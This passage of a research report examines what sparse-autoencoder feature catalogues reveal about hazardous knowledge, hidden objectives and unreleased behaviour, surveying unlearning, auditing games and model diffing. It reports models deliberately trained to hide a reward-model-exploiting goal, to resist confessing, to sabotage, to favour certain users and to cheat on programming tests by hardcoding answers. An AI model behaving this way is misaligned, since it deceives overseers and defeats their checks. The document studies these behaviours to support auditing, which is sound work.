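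If the model had needed the feature to answer correctly, setting it to zero should have made the answer worse. Losing the knowledge should also have left the model guessing, not certain of something false. The feature was active mostly on the text of the correct option, so the strong negative value may mainly have steered the model away from that option.

The choice of feature still mattered. When the researchers suppressed other random features that were active on the question, some had no effect and others caused large side effects. Only suppressing biology features changed the answer with few side effects.

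Suppressing ten to twenty features at once in Gemma 2 2B removed a significant share of the correct answers. Farrell and colleagues compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. At similar levels of removal, suppressing features harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text less.

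They then tested whether the features' own vectors mattered. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they pushed the model's state along the vector of a randomly chosen feature instead. This removed far fewer correct answers on Gemma 2 2B, but on Gemma 2B the random vectors worked as well as the real ones. In Gemma 2B, the chosen features seem to have been useful mainly for detecting when to intervene, and any strong push at that point was enough to spoil the answer.

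### Detecting the topic and blocking the answer

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) builds a method around such an alarm. The method measures the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one of about 20 chosen features is active. If that share exceeds a threshold, usually set using ordinary text, the method forces all the chosen features to a large negative value. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

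Gemma 2 2B originally answered 522 WMDP biology questions correctly in every order of the answer choices. The new method reduced its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 29.64%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reduced it to 50.00%, and the earlier method of Farrell and colleagues to 59.22%. All three methods preserved about 99% of the model's correct answers on general-knowledge questions.

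In a further experiment, they chose features purely by label, searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking the 20 most relevant features for each, without using any hazardous text. After they tuned the threshold, these features outperformed both RMU and the earlier SAE method. This is the most direct evidence that someone can use labels to find features that matter.

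But the search term was "Biology", which covers harmless biology as well as hazardous biology. The general-knowledge questions in the biology test came from history, computer science, geography and human ageing, so the test couldn't show whether the method also blocked harmless biology. A reviewer has to distinguish ordinary virology from weapons knowledge, and the experiment provides no evidence that labels can do that. Muhamed and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee complete removal and that feature labels aren't always reliable.

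A more recent method, ARIA, blocks answers without trying to remove knowledge from the model. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a detector on feature activity, and when it recognizes a forbidden topic, the system replaces the model's response with "I don't know". On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this reduced the accuracy of two small open models to 0.00%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero shows only that the models had stopped answering. Beforehand, they scored only about 33% and 32%, which corresponds to knowing roughly a tenth of the answers after correcting for guesses.

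Li and colleagues traced some of the cybersecurity detector's false alarms to a feature that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the responses used to train the detector. A feature that is often active on a hazardous dataset may therefore reflect how the dataset is written.

ARIA is especially useful for judging catalogues because it doesn't change the model's weights. The model's internal activity on any given text stays the same, so an SAE trained on that activity would give the same catalogue with or without ARIA. ARIA lowers the test score from about 33% to zero, but a reader can't tell from the labels whether the public is using the system that includes it.

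*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the internal activity of the open model Zephyr-7B, again without changing its weights. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than one point. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) checks for a wider range of side effects, including effects on truthfulness and mathematical reasoning, but still measures forgetting by a drop in WMDP accuracy.

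The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research that found existing unlearning methods no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. It also reports that some methods accidentally teach a model to treat certain words as triggers, so it gives worse answers to harmless questions containing those words.

A label can point to a feature that responds to a topic, but none of these experiments shows that it locates the answers. The best evidence that it might is the test with random vectors on Gemma 2 2B, where the features' own vectors worked much better than random ones. That suggests some specific connection between those features and the answers. The result didn't hold for Gemma 2B, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a model close in size to a leading closed one.

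### Features as detectors of dangerous prompts

There is better evidence that hazard features show what a model represents. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Some classifiers received the activity of SAE features, while others, called linear probes, received the raw numbers from the model's internal state.

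The two approaches performed about equally well. Using a dictionary of 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature classifier did slightly better than the probe on synthetic prompts and slightly worse on a dataset called "human". It had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoded form, scoring 0.96 to the probe's 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat this work as preliminary and recommend considering the simpler probe where performance matters most.

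Features did make mistakes easier to find. The researchers read the examples for the most important features and found that the classifier had learned to treat a formatting pattern as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The pattern was common in the harmless training prompts but was unrelated to how dangerous a request was. The probe had learned the same shortcut, but reading its raw numbers would not have revealed it.

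These classifiers only classify the request, so their success doesn't show that the model could answer it. The researchers also added biology text when they trained their SAEs, to get better biology features. A catalogue made without that added text may have fewer or vaguer hazard features.

### How the SAE's settings change the count

The number of hazard labels depends heavily on how researchers built the dictionary, though a large number looks more alarming than a small one. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 1,758 safety-related features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The catalogue covers pornography, politics, violence and terror, but not biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

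To find candidate features, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible, except that only one prompt in each pair contained the sensitive concept. A feature qualified if it was active on enough of the prompts with the concept and on few of the others. A language model then wrote the labels.

Before building the full catalogue, the researchers trained several SAEs, each with 20,480 features, on the same layer of the model. Most used the output of the layer's MLP, a part of the network that processes each token separately, and one used the residual stream. The researchers also varied K, the number of features that the SAE may use for each token.

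| Source of the activity | K | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 505 |

The number of safety features ranged from 0 to 1,160, even though every row used the same model with the same knowledge. The SAE that reconstructed the model's activity most accurately had none. Weng and colleagues suggest that an SAE that can use more features per token has fewer features for rare subjects such as safety.

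The share of understandable labels also depended on which model wrote them. The researchers counted a label as understandable if the activity it predicted had a correlation above 0.2 with the real activity. 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels met this standard, compared with 72% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 43% of QwQ-32B's. A team could nearly double its number of usable hazard labels by switching from QwQ-32B to DeepSeek-R1.

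A reviewer therefore shouldn't conclude that one company's model is more dangerous than another's because its catalogue has more hazard labels. Companies also define hazards differently. The SAEs in this study were trained on prompts about politics, violence and terror, and few American companies would list politics as a hazard alongside the other two.

### Why a missing label doesn't show missing knowledge

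The empty row in the table above is one of several good reasons not to accept a catalogue with no hazard labels as evidence that its owner's model is safe.

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has, even in the one layer they studied. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training Sonnet did. Even a very large catalogue may therefore cover only a small part of what the model represents.

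Rare subjects are the most likely to be missing from a catalogue, because they fall below the frequency threshold. Sonnet, for example, could name London boroughs that had no feature. The details that would help an attacker most are probably rare in ordinary text, while general discussion of the threat is common. A catalogue could therefore easily have a label for "biological weapons" but none for the specialised knowledge that would make the model dangerous.

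A model can also represent a hazardous idea through a combination of ordinary features. In the experiment that chose features by label, a search for "Biology", with no mention of a hazard required, was enough to find features that were active on hazardous questions.

Some of the information lies in the residual, the part of the model's activations that the dictionary doesn't capture. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual alone and were surprised that it recognized dangerous prompts about as well as the features did. They didn't investigate why, but they suspect that shrinkage leaves a little of every feature in the residual. Whatever the reason, deleting the hazard features from a catalogue doesn't mean the model has stopped representing the hazard.

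A labelling model trained to avoid dangerous subjects could also obscure a hazard, for example by describing a feature as "technical laboratory terms" when its examples are plainly about weapons. I know of no study that has measured how often this happens. A reviewer can test for it by having a second, less restricted model relabel a sample of the features most active on hazardous text.

### Comparing labels with capability tests

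Labels might still indicate which subjects a single model knows more about. If a dictionary divides one hazardous subject into many narrow features and another into a few broad ones, the model might know more about the first. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing labels with capability scores topic by topic. The procedure below would make that comparison, and all of it should happen inside the enclave.

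1. Choose the topics before searching the catalogue. Muhamed and colleagues give the size of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity parts as 1,273 and 1,987 questions, so 20 topics would have about 160 questions each. If the model answers half of a topic's questions correctly, a sample of that size measures its score to within about 8 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. For each topic, also estimate how often it occurs in the SAE's training text.

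2. Count only hazard labels that survive checking, since most hits in a raw search can be false. The paired prompts from *Safe-SAIL* are useful here. A feature that is just as active when the hazardous concept is absent should not count.

3. Grade how specific each label is. For example, give 1 to a label for a whole field, 2 to one for a branch of it and 3 to one for a particular technique. Two people should grade independently, without knowing the test scores. Their list will be a guide to the most sensitive parts of the catalogue, so it should stay in the enclave too.

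4. Test the model with the options in every order, then again with the questions deleted. Record refusals separately from wrong answers. If the owner has a version of the model without safety training, test that as well, because refusals can hide knowledge.

5. Rank the topics by number of labels, by number of specific labels and by test score, and compare the rankings. Repeat the count with a second dictionary that uses different settings. If the order of the topics changes, the count mostly reflects the SAE.

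For the comparison, the reviewer can use Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of topics and *d* is the difference between a topic's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 20 topics, unrelated rankings would give a correlation above about 0.45 or below about −0.45 roughly one time in 20.

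A high correlation could still be misleading, because common topics tend to get more features and the model has also had more chances to learn about them. The table shows an invented example with six topics. "Specific labels" are those graded 3, and the scores are corrected for guessing.

| Topic | Mentions per million tokens | Hazard labels | Specific labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology A | 40 | 90 | 27 | 55% |
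| Biology B | 40 | 84 | 20 | 57% |
| Chemistry A | 10 | 33 | 9 | 38% |
| Chemistry B | 10 | 30 | 6 | 41% |
| Cybersecurity A | 2 | 9 | 2 | 20% |
| Cybersecurity B | 2 | 7 | 1 | 24% |

Every topic's rank by labels differs from its rank by score by exactly one place, so the sum of the squared differences is 6:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

Within each pair of equally common topics, the one with more labels, and more specific ones, has the lower score. The overall pattern is therefore weaker support than it appears for the idea that labels track knowledge, because the labels here add no information beyond topic frequency. A reviewer should compare topics of similar frequency or use a statistical model that accounts for frequency.

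A more convincing test would compare two small models that the owner trains on the same text, except that one never sees the documents about certain hazards. The owner would then build a dictionary for each, with the same settings and the same SAE training text, and check whether the labels disappear where the scores fall. If the labels stay, they come largely from the SAE's training text. This test is also untested, and a result from small models might not carry over to the owner's main one.

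If specific labels turn out to track scores, the reviewer should treat them as more sensitive than broad ones, because an outsider could learn from them which hazardous subjects the model is strongest in. Until someone tests this, a hazard label that has passed the accuracy checks is reasonable evidence that the model represents a topic, but weak evidence that the model can answer questions on it.

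Evaluators can study whether a model can help someone carry out an attack by giving people a harmless task that requires similar skills, with and without the model's help, or by having the model work on a simulated computer network. Multiple-choice questions are not enough because they don't measure whether a model can plan a long task, notice a user's mistakes or explain a practical step to a beginner. When developers base their announced capability levels on practical tests like these, those levels are a better guide than any label. No study appears to have checked whether hazard labels predict the results of such tests, so a reviewer has no basis for inferring from even a specific label that the model could give an attacker practical help.

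## Checking for hidden or unreleased behaviour

A developer may train a new behaviour into a model well before announcing it, such as a personality for a new app, a function like booking medical appointments, or a rule about which requests to refuse. A model could also have a goal that it conceals from its users, and perhaps from its developer. The owner in the example request will want to know whether a catalogue of 12 million labels reveals any of this.

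Nobody seems to have tested whether hidden or unreleased behaviour can be found with a catalogue alone. The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which some researchers plant a behaviour in a model and others, the auditors, try to find it. Auditors can usually talk to the model and see which features are active as it answers. Someone with only the catalogue can do neither, and would probably succeed less often.

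### A concealed goal in a Claude model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude model the secret aim of exploiting mistakes in reward models to get higher scores. A reward model is a second model that scores a chat model's answers, and developers often use one to train the chat model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained in two stages. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a fake Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors could easily notice the chocolate in its recipes, but to win they had to find the single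 motive behind all the odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in the game depended crucially on access to the training data.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game and reported the results in a 2025 post, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

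However, the SAE's usefulness depended on its training text. Agents could succeed when the SAE was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but they failed when those documents were left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that an SAE trained on the model's own data is essentially a complicated way to search that data. If so, a catalogue built from the owner's internal documents could expose a planned behaviour, while one built for the same model from public text might not.

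### Finding the goal without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether auditors could succeed without the training data. They compared SAEs with their own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an internal state in sentences. They trained both on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an audit counted as successful if the agent's report established that the model knew its habits matched documented flaws in reward models.

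Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in either setting.

The SAEs had features for some of the habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. So a catalogue built from general text might list a habit but not the reason for it. The habit would also be easy to overlook, because a feature for chocolate in recipes looks ordinary among millions of others.

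These figures come from one planted goal, and they depend partly on the grading. The researchers extended an earlier rubric because it gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, the kind an NLA provides, and then tuned the automatic grader until its scores matched their own judgement on 22 reports. The results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a later one often mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

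Sometimes a plain text search worked best. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text did better than agents that could search everything. They searched for "reward model" or a similar phrase and found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data tended to search the post-training material, which didn't contain the paper.

A team might also ask to export a file of NLA explanations along with its labels. I would treat the explanations as more sensitive than the labels, because some explanations named the Oxford study directly, even when the prompt was general. NLA explanations are also sometimes false. For instance, they can describe a phrase that isn't in the text, so an explanation that seems to reveal a product could be wrong and still cause trouble for the owner.

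### Fourteen planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, to compare auditing tools on more than one hidden behaviour. They taught every behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each with both of two methods for training the model not to confess. Some of the behaviours resemble things a company might do quietly. These include promoting itself, trying to make users emotionally attached, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

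An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the agent read how the target model continued them, without looking at the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided little benefit on any type of model.

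For the SAE tool, the researchers used a dictionary that Goodfire had published for the ordinary Llama model. They ran 50 general prompts through each target, recorded the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded the positions where those features had no common theme. Since the dictionary was made for the ordinary model, its labels would be the same for all 56 variants, and someone with only the dictionary couldn't have told the variants apart. Anything the tool revealed about a variant had to come from the activity recorded on that model.

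The SAE did help in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone raised a specific law. The model's active features included some about AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The table shows how often the agent found the behaviour in one version of this model.

| Tool given to the agent | Successful runs out of 16 |
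|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that answers questions about internal states) | 14 |
| Varied openings for the target's replies, written by a helper model | 15 |
| Varied texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 15 |

In another case the agent had the right feature but missed its significance. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. One of its active features concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A competitor who already suspected something specific would be more likely to recognize such a clue.

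None of the tools that read the model's internals helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. A function that a company switches on for a single customer could be just as hard to find, because general prompts wouldn't trigger it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If the same labels can describe many versions of a model, the changes in activity between versions may be more revealing than the labels. Researchers call the search for such changes model diffing. In a simple form, they run the same prompts through the model before and after further training and calculate the change in each feature's average activity:

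$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Suppose training raises a sarcasm feature's average activity from 1 to 5 and a politeness feature's from 8 to 9. The changes are 4 and 1, so sarcasm ranks higher, although it is still less active than politeness.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model. Emergent misalignment can occur when a model is fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field and then starts to behave badly in general. For example, after training on wrong car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

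The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their activity rose, and kept about the top 1,000. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. They interpreted these ten by looking at the public texts that activated each one most.

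The most influential of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, particularly those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the unpleasant ones.

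The ranking alone would not have identified these ten features. Only one of them was among the ten largest rises, and four were among the hundred largest. The researchers needed the steering tests to find the rest, and an outsider with two catalogues couldn't run those. But a list of the hundred largest rises would have been a good clue, since the four on it were the toxic persona and three kinds of sarcasm. The same four were in the top hundred when the researchers compared activity on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts.

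The researchers also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad answers. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the test of bad behaviour. That score rose above zero only when bad answers made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. Measuring feature activity can therefore reveal a change in training that ordinary testing misses.

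Wang and colleagues describe this case as relatively straightforward. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, it was easy to produce, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. An owner's normal fine-tuning is longer and covers many more subjects, so a single new behaviour should be harder to pick out.

### The same features in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates these results on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. They measured how this changed each model's internal state, on average, just before it began its answer, then looked for the features whose vectors most closely matched the direction of that change. From the 200 closest matches among about 131,000 features, they picked ten per model that seemed relevant.

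The labels covered familiar subjects, including jailbreaks, fictional villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Switching off the ten features in a single layer significantly reduced the rate of bad answers, though not to zero.

In Llama, the chosen features also rose surprisingly strongly after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. A reviewer who saw only the rise might have wrongly accused the developer of training on harmful material.

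A larger study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), sorted the features that changed most in several models. Most were unrelated to good or bad behaviour and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But the same few groups rose in every model: jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. Features for refusals, empathetic language and responding to people in crisis fell. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers, where many researchers train their SAEs.

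Decreases in feature activity also matter for an export. If an owner quietly relaxed its rules on medical questions, the clearest sign might be that refusal features became less active.

### Comparing models from different companies

The methods above compare two versions of one model. A crosscoder can compare unrelated models, because it is trained on both at once and gives each feature two vectors, one per model. Researchers can measure how far a feature belongs to model A from the lengths of its vectors:

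$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^A \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature with lengths of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B scores 0.9, so it belongs mostly to A. A score of 0.5 means both models share it equally. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) sets aside part of the dictionary for features that only one model may use.

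Researchers found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had expected the political features from earlier research, but hadn't known about the copyright feature.

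This is about as close as published work comes to discovering another company's product behaviour from features. A second feature in the same model made it identify itself as ChatGPT, but the automatic label described it only as a general "OpenAI" feature, so someone reading only the labels would have missed this behaviour.

The method is also unreliable on details. Most features assigned to a single model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad feature for the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five training runs, but narrower features, such as one for the official position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't claim to know whether the developers trained these behaviours in deliberately or whether they came from the training data.

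An enclave team could apply the same method to a closed model and an open one. The features unique to the closed model would form a short list of ways it might be unusual, which a competitor could use much more easily than a general catalogue. The reviewer should ask whether a requested dictionary was trained on more than one model.

A competitor who can talk to both models may not need dictionaries to compare them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as an SAE-based one, and tended to find more abstract differences. Comparing dictionaries may therefore add little for behaviour the owner has already released, but it could add far more for a version that outsiders can't yet use.

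### Why two catalogues can reveal more than one

Suppose the enclave team exports a catalogue in March and another in September, after the owner has fine-tuned the model. The team uses the same dictionary both times and measures activity on the same chat prompts. The table shows four invented entries.

| Label | Active per million tokens, March | Active per million tokens, September | September divided by March |
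|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | 410 | 402 | 1.0 |
| Python error messages | 950 | 1,010 | 1.1 |
| Polite apologies | 620 | 655 | 1.1 |
| Offers to book a medical appointment | 3 | 96 | 32 |

A reviewer could reasonably approve either file on its own, because text about medical appointments is common on the web and a feature for it is unsurprising. Together, the files suggest that the owner is building a booking service.

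Comparing the two exports also makes the catalogue much quicker to search. Reading all 12 million labels would take one person almost 17 years, but if only 3,000 features changed more than fivefold between exports, reading their labels would take just over eight hours.

The comparison is harder if the team trains a new dictionary each time. As the checks on label accuracy showed, two dictionaries of the same model can differ greatly, so many labels would appear or vanish even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose 30% of features have no close match when the team retrains on the unchanged model, and 31% when it retrains on the fine-tuned one. In a catalogue of 12 million, that is 3.6 million unmatched features versus 3.72 million. At most a small share of the differences would come from the fine-tuning, and the team couldn't tell from the labels which ones.

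Reusing a dictionary makes researchers' results comparable over time, but it also gives outsiders the clearest view of what the owner has changed. A new dictionary makes that comparison less clear, but it might include features that the old one missed. When a dictionary is reused, leaving out the activity counts removes most of the risk, because the labels may then be identical in both files.

The number of pairs that can be compared also grows quickly, from one with two catalogues to ten with five. A reviewer who considers each request separately will miss all of these comparisons.

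### How well planted behaviours stand in for product secrets

Planted behaviours make good tests because the researchers know the right answer. But they differ from an owner's real secrets in several ways, some of which make them easier to find and others harder.

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find in a model's internals than behaviours that develop more diffusely. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this possibility, citing research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. Their own results also varied widely with the type of training. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for models taught through documents and trained less strongly against confessing, but 22.2% for models taught through example conversations and trained more strongly against it.

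A product secret may not need much concealment inside the model. An unreleased appointment service would probably describe itself to anyone who asked. It stays secret because outsiders can't talk to the model, so the model may not have had the training against confession that makes audits harder. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on models that behaved badly without hiding it. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't accuse two harmless ones. But this person could question the models, which a reader of a catalogue can't do.

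The tools look less useful for behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading variable names, and then edit the prompts to see what changed the behaviour. Other AI agents had to predict whether a given edit would matter. Agents that could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

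The researchers chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. Their earlier success with planted behaviour therefore didn't carry over. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their behaviours were simple and that the tools may do better on sophisticated ones. Their task also differs from a leak, because a competitor may want to know only that a behaviour exists, not what causes it.

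Researchers have sometimes discovered unknown facts about a model's training by examining its internals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA explanations suggesting that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. However, they had already seen the behaviour and could inspect the training data.

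There is no well-known case of a feature catalogue revealing an unannounced product or a concealed behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely release full catalogues of closed models, and a company that suffered such a leak would have little reason to publicize it.

### Checks for the reviewer

As with the earlier checks, the search terms and results should stay in the enclave.

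1. Search the labels and snippets for internal names. The list should include code names for models and products, the names of planned personas, internal tools and unannounced customers, along with common misspellings. Many code names are ordinary words, so if a product is called "Orchard", most of the hits will be about fruit. The reviewer can set aside any snippet that the team has traced to a public document from before the project began.

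2. Search for descriptions of each unreleased function as well. A labelling model that has never heard of "Orchard" will describe what it sees in the snippets, perhaps as "assistant arranges a doctor's visit". Somebody who knows the product should write ten or so descriptions of it, and a language model can then rank the labels by how closely they match. The reviewer should read the snippets for the closest matches.

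3. Compare the request with the last approved catalogue, and with earlier ones if they still exist outside the enclave. If the team has reused a dictionary, sort the features by the change in their activity counts. If it has trained a new one, match the features by their vectors, which the enclave holds even when the export leaves them out. To find out how much of the difference is noise, have the team train a second dictionary on the old model with a different random start and match that too.

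4. Look at the features that changed during fine-tuning, even if this is the team's first request. Run the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts, some of them general and some close to the unreleased function. Read the snippets for the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. At the reading speed assumed earlier, this takes about 22 hours. As a control, fine-tune a copy of the old model on unrelated harmless data and discount any feature that changes by a similar amount there.

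5. Test the export on people who don't know the answer. Fine-tune a copy of the model to have an invented product function, build a catalogue in the usual way and give it to 15 readers, together with the last approved one. Let each reader make ten guesses about the new function, and give the same task to a second group that has only the old catalogue. If none of the 15 succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 18%, by the same calculation as for the planted test strings.

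## Estimating how much the catalogue would help an attacker

A catalogue can reveal something true about a model without making an attack easier, because the attacker may already know it from a textbook, the developer's announcements or asking the model a few questions. The reviewer therefore has to estimate the marginal uplift, which is how much more an attacker could do with the catalogue than without it. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success using everything already available and a 2.2% chance after the catalogue leaks, the marginal uplift is 0.2 percentage points.

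### Why a list of topics could be dangerous

Someone who wants to misuse a model can only ask about topics they have heard of, and if the model refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. A catalogue could help with both problems. Its labels describe what the model represents, including subjects it always refuses to discuss, and a search for one well-known hazard could turn up a related technique that the attacker would not have thought to ask about.

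An attacker could also search a downloaded copy of the catalogue for years without the developer knowing, whereas developers monitor the questions people put to their commercial models.

For a label to help in this way, four things have to be true. The label must be accurate, the model must be able to give useful help on the topic, the attacker must be able to get that help, and the attacker must not have found the topic some other way. Suppose the chances are 70%, 30%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

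$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0042$$

About one alarming label in 240 would then help an attacker, so a catalogue with 600 such labels would contain two or three that did. The figures are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them, so the evidence for each figure matters.

### A framework from the debate on open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) dealt with a similar problem. Critics had warned that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, though much of it was already on the internet. The paper proposed six steps for working out how much risk a model adds, and these steps also suit a catalogue.

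| Step | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would use the file, for what, and with what resources? |
| Existing risk | What could they do without it? |
| Existing defences | What stops them now? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What shows that the file would get them further? |
| Ease of defence | Could the owner limit the damage after a leak, for example by monitoring the exposed topics more closely? |
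| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer, such as theft of the weights? |

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that these six are insufficient to show that open models add risk, but not necessarily wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgement dates from early 2024, and models have become far better at finding flaws since. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and the available defences were weak.

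By analogy, a catalogue that repeats a textbook's contents page would help an attacker little, but one that lets a beginner skip work that used to require an expert could help a lot.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks and doesn't weigh them against benefits. The first limitation matters here because part of the worry is about topics nobody has thought of. A reviewer can't list those in advance, though a trial could measure how often people find them.

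### Attackers with and without the weights

The uplift depends on whether the attacker can only send prompts to the model or also holds its weights.

| Attacker | Labels without vectors | Labels with vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send prompts | Gains suggestions about what to ask | Gains little more, since prompts can't set a feature's activity |
| Also holds the weights | Saves some time when exploring the model | Can steer the model's features directly, without training a dictionary |

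An attacker who has a closed model's weights must have stolen them or be an insider. That person can ask the model unlimited questions without monitoring or risk of a ban, and can also train it further. Labels would be of limited use as a guide, because the attacker could easily test topics directly. Without the vectors, the attacker would have to train a new dictionary to match a label to anything in the weights.

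Adding the vectors removes that obstacle and saves the attacker from having to train a large dictionary. But the vectors help only an attacker who steals the weights. If the chance that somebody steals them, even years after the export, is 1%, the reviewer should count 1% of the help that the vectors would give a thief.

### What developers have already announced

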